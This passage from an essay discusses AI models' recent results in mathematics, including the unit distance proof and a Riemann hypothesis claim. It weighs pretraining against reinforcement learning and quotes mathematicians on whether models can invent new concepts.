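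Search can still make up for a weaker model, at least partly. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs many agents on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and carries partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. Its developers gave it the unit distance problem without internet access. After 15 rounds it had a 22-page draft built on the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that more than one company's model could find the idea. But the developers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they already knew that this kind of system had a good chance of solving it.

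*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures for pretraining loss. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's code, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Between the two models, the typical probability that the base model gave to the next token rose from about 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.7.

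The timing fits Pachocki's view that other methods mostly make use of what pretraining provides. However, the loss measures only the base model, and reinforcement learning and the use of long chains of thought could have improved over the same period. A lower loss may also have made reinforcement learning more effective, as it did in the chess experiments, in which case it makes little sense to divide the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

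Defenders can therefore still hold the sharpening claim, but they can no longer use it to predict that models trained this way will stay within known mathematics. If a base model already had the ability to disprove Erdős's conjecture, then base models have far more ability than most people supposed in 2025. Harth's telepathy reply is unaffected, because it was not a prediction that models would fail.

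### Solving problems and inventing concepts

Most of the first half of Ruthenis's objection no longer holds, because models have solved several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Ruthenis's other example, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open. The second half was that a checker can't reward the choice of good concepts and questions. None of these proofs directly refutes that, since humans wrote the list of 4,000 problems and Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis.

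Daniel Litt, one of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, said that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous results from AI have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving whichever turn out to be solvable. In his own field, arithmetic geometry, many people work on long programmes of research, and he thought that well-known problems there usually need new theory and are seldom solved by a clever argument. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website devoted to Erdős's problems, said that the counterexample showed number theory has more to offer geometry than mathematicians had suspected, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

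Others think models are already close to the more ambitious kind of mathematics. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of the October solutions deeply creative. He recognised one of his favourite techniques in both, although he thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. It is impressive that the model found other uses for the technique, but the technique itself was Sauer's. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 papers once they understood them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

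The partial result on the zeta function comes closer to inventing a tool. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, a method for isolating numbers such as primes, although its stated main contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the same release cite it, and an outside follow-up appeared within days. Ruthenis had hoped mathematicians might find hints of new theories in such proofs, and this is an early sign that they could.

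Citations like these also suggest how a trainer might reward part of what Ruthenis thought was out of reach. Suppose a model proposes a definition, and other copies of the model then attempt a thousand open problems, half of the copies with the definition and half without. If the copies with the definition solve more problems or find shorter proofs, the definition earns a reward that a program can calculate. This would favour concepts that help with questions people have already asked. It could still give no reward to a concept like category theory, which became valuable partly because it led mathematicians to ask different questions.
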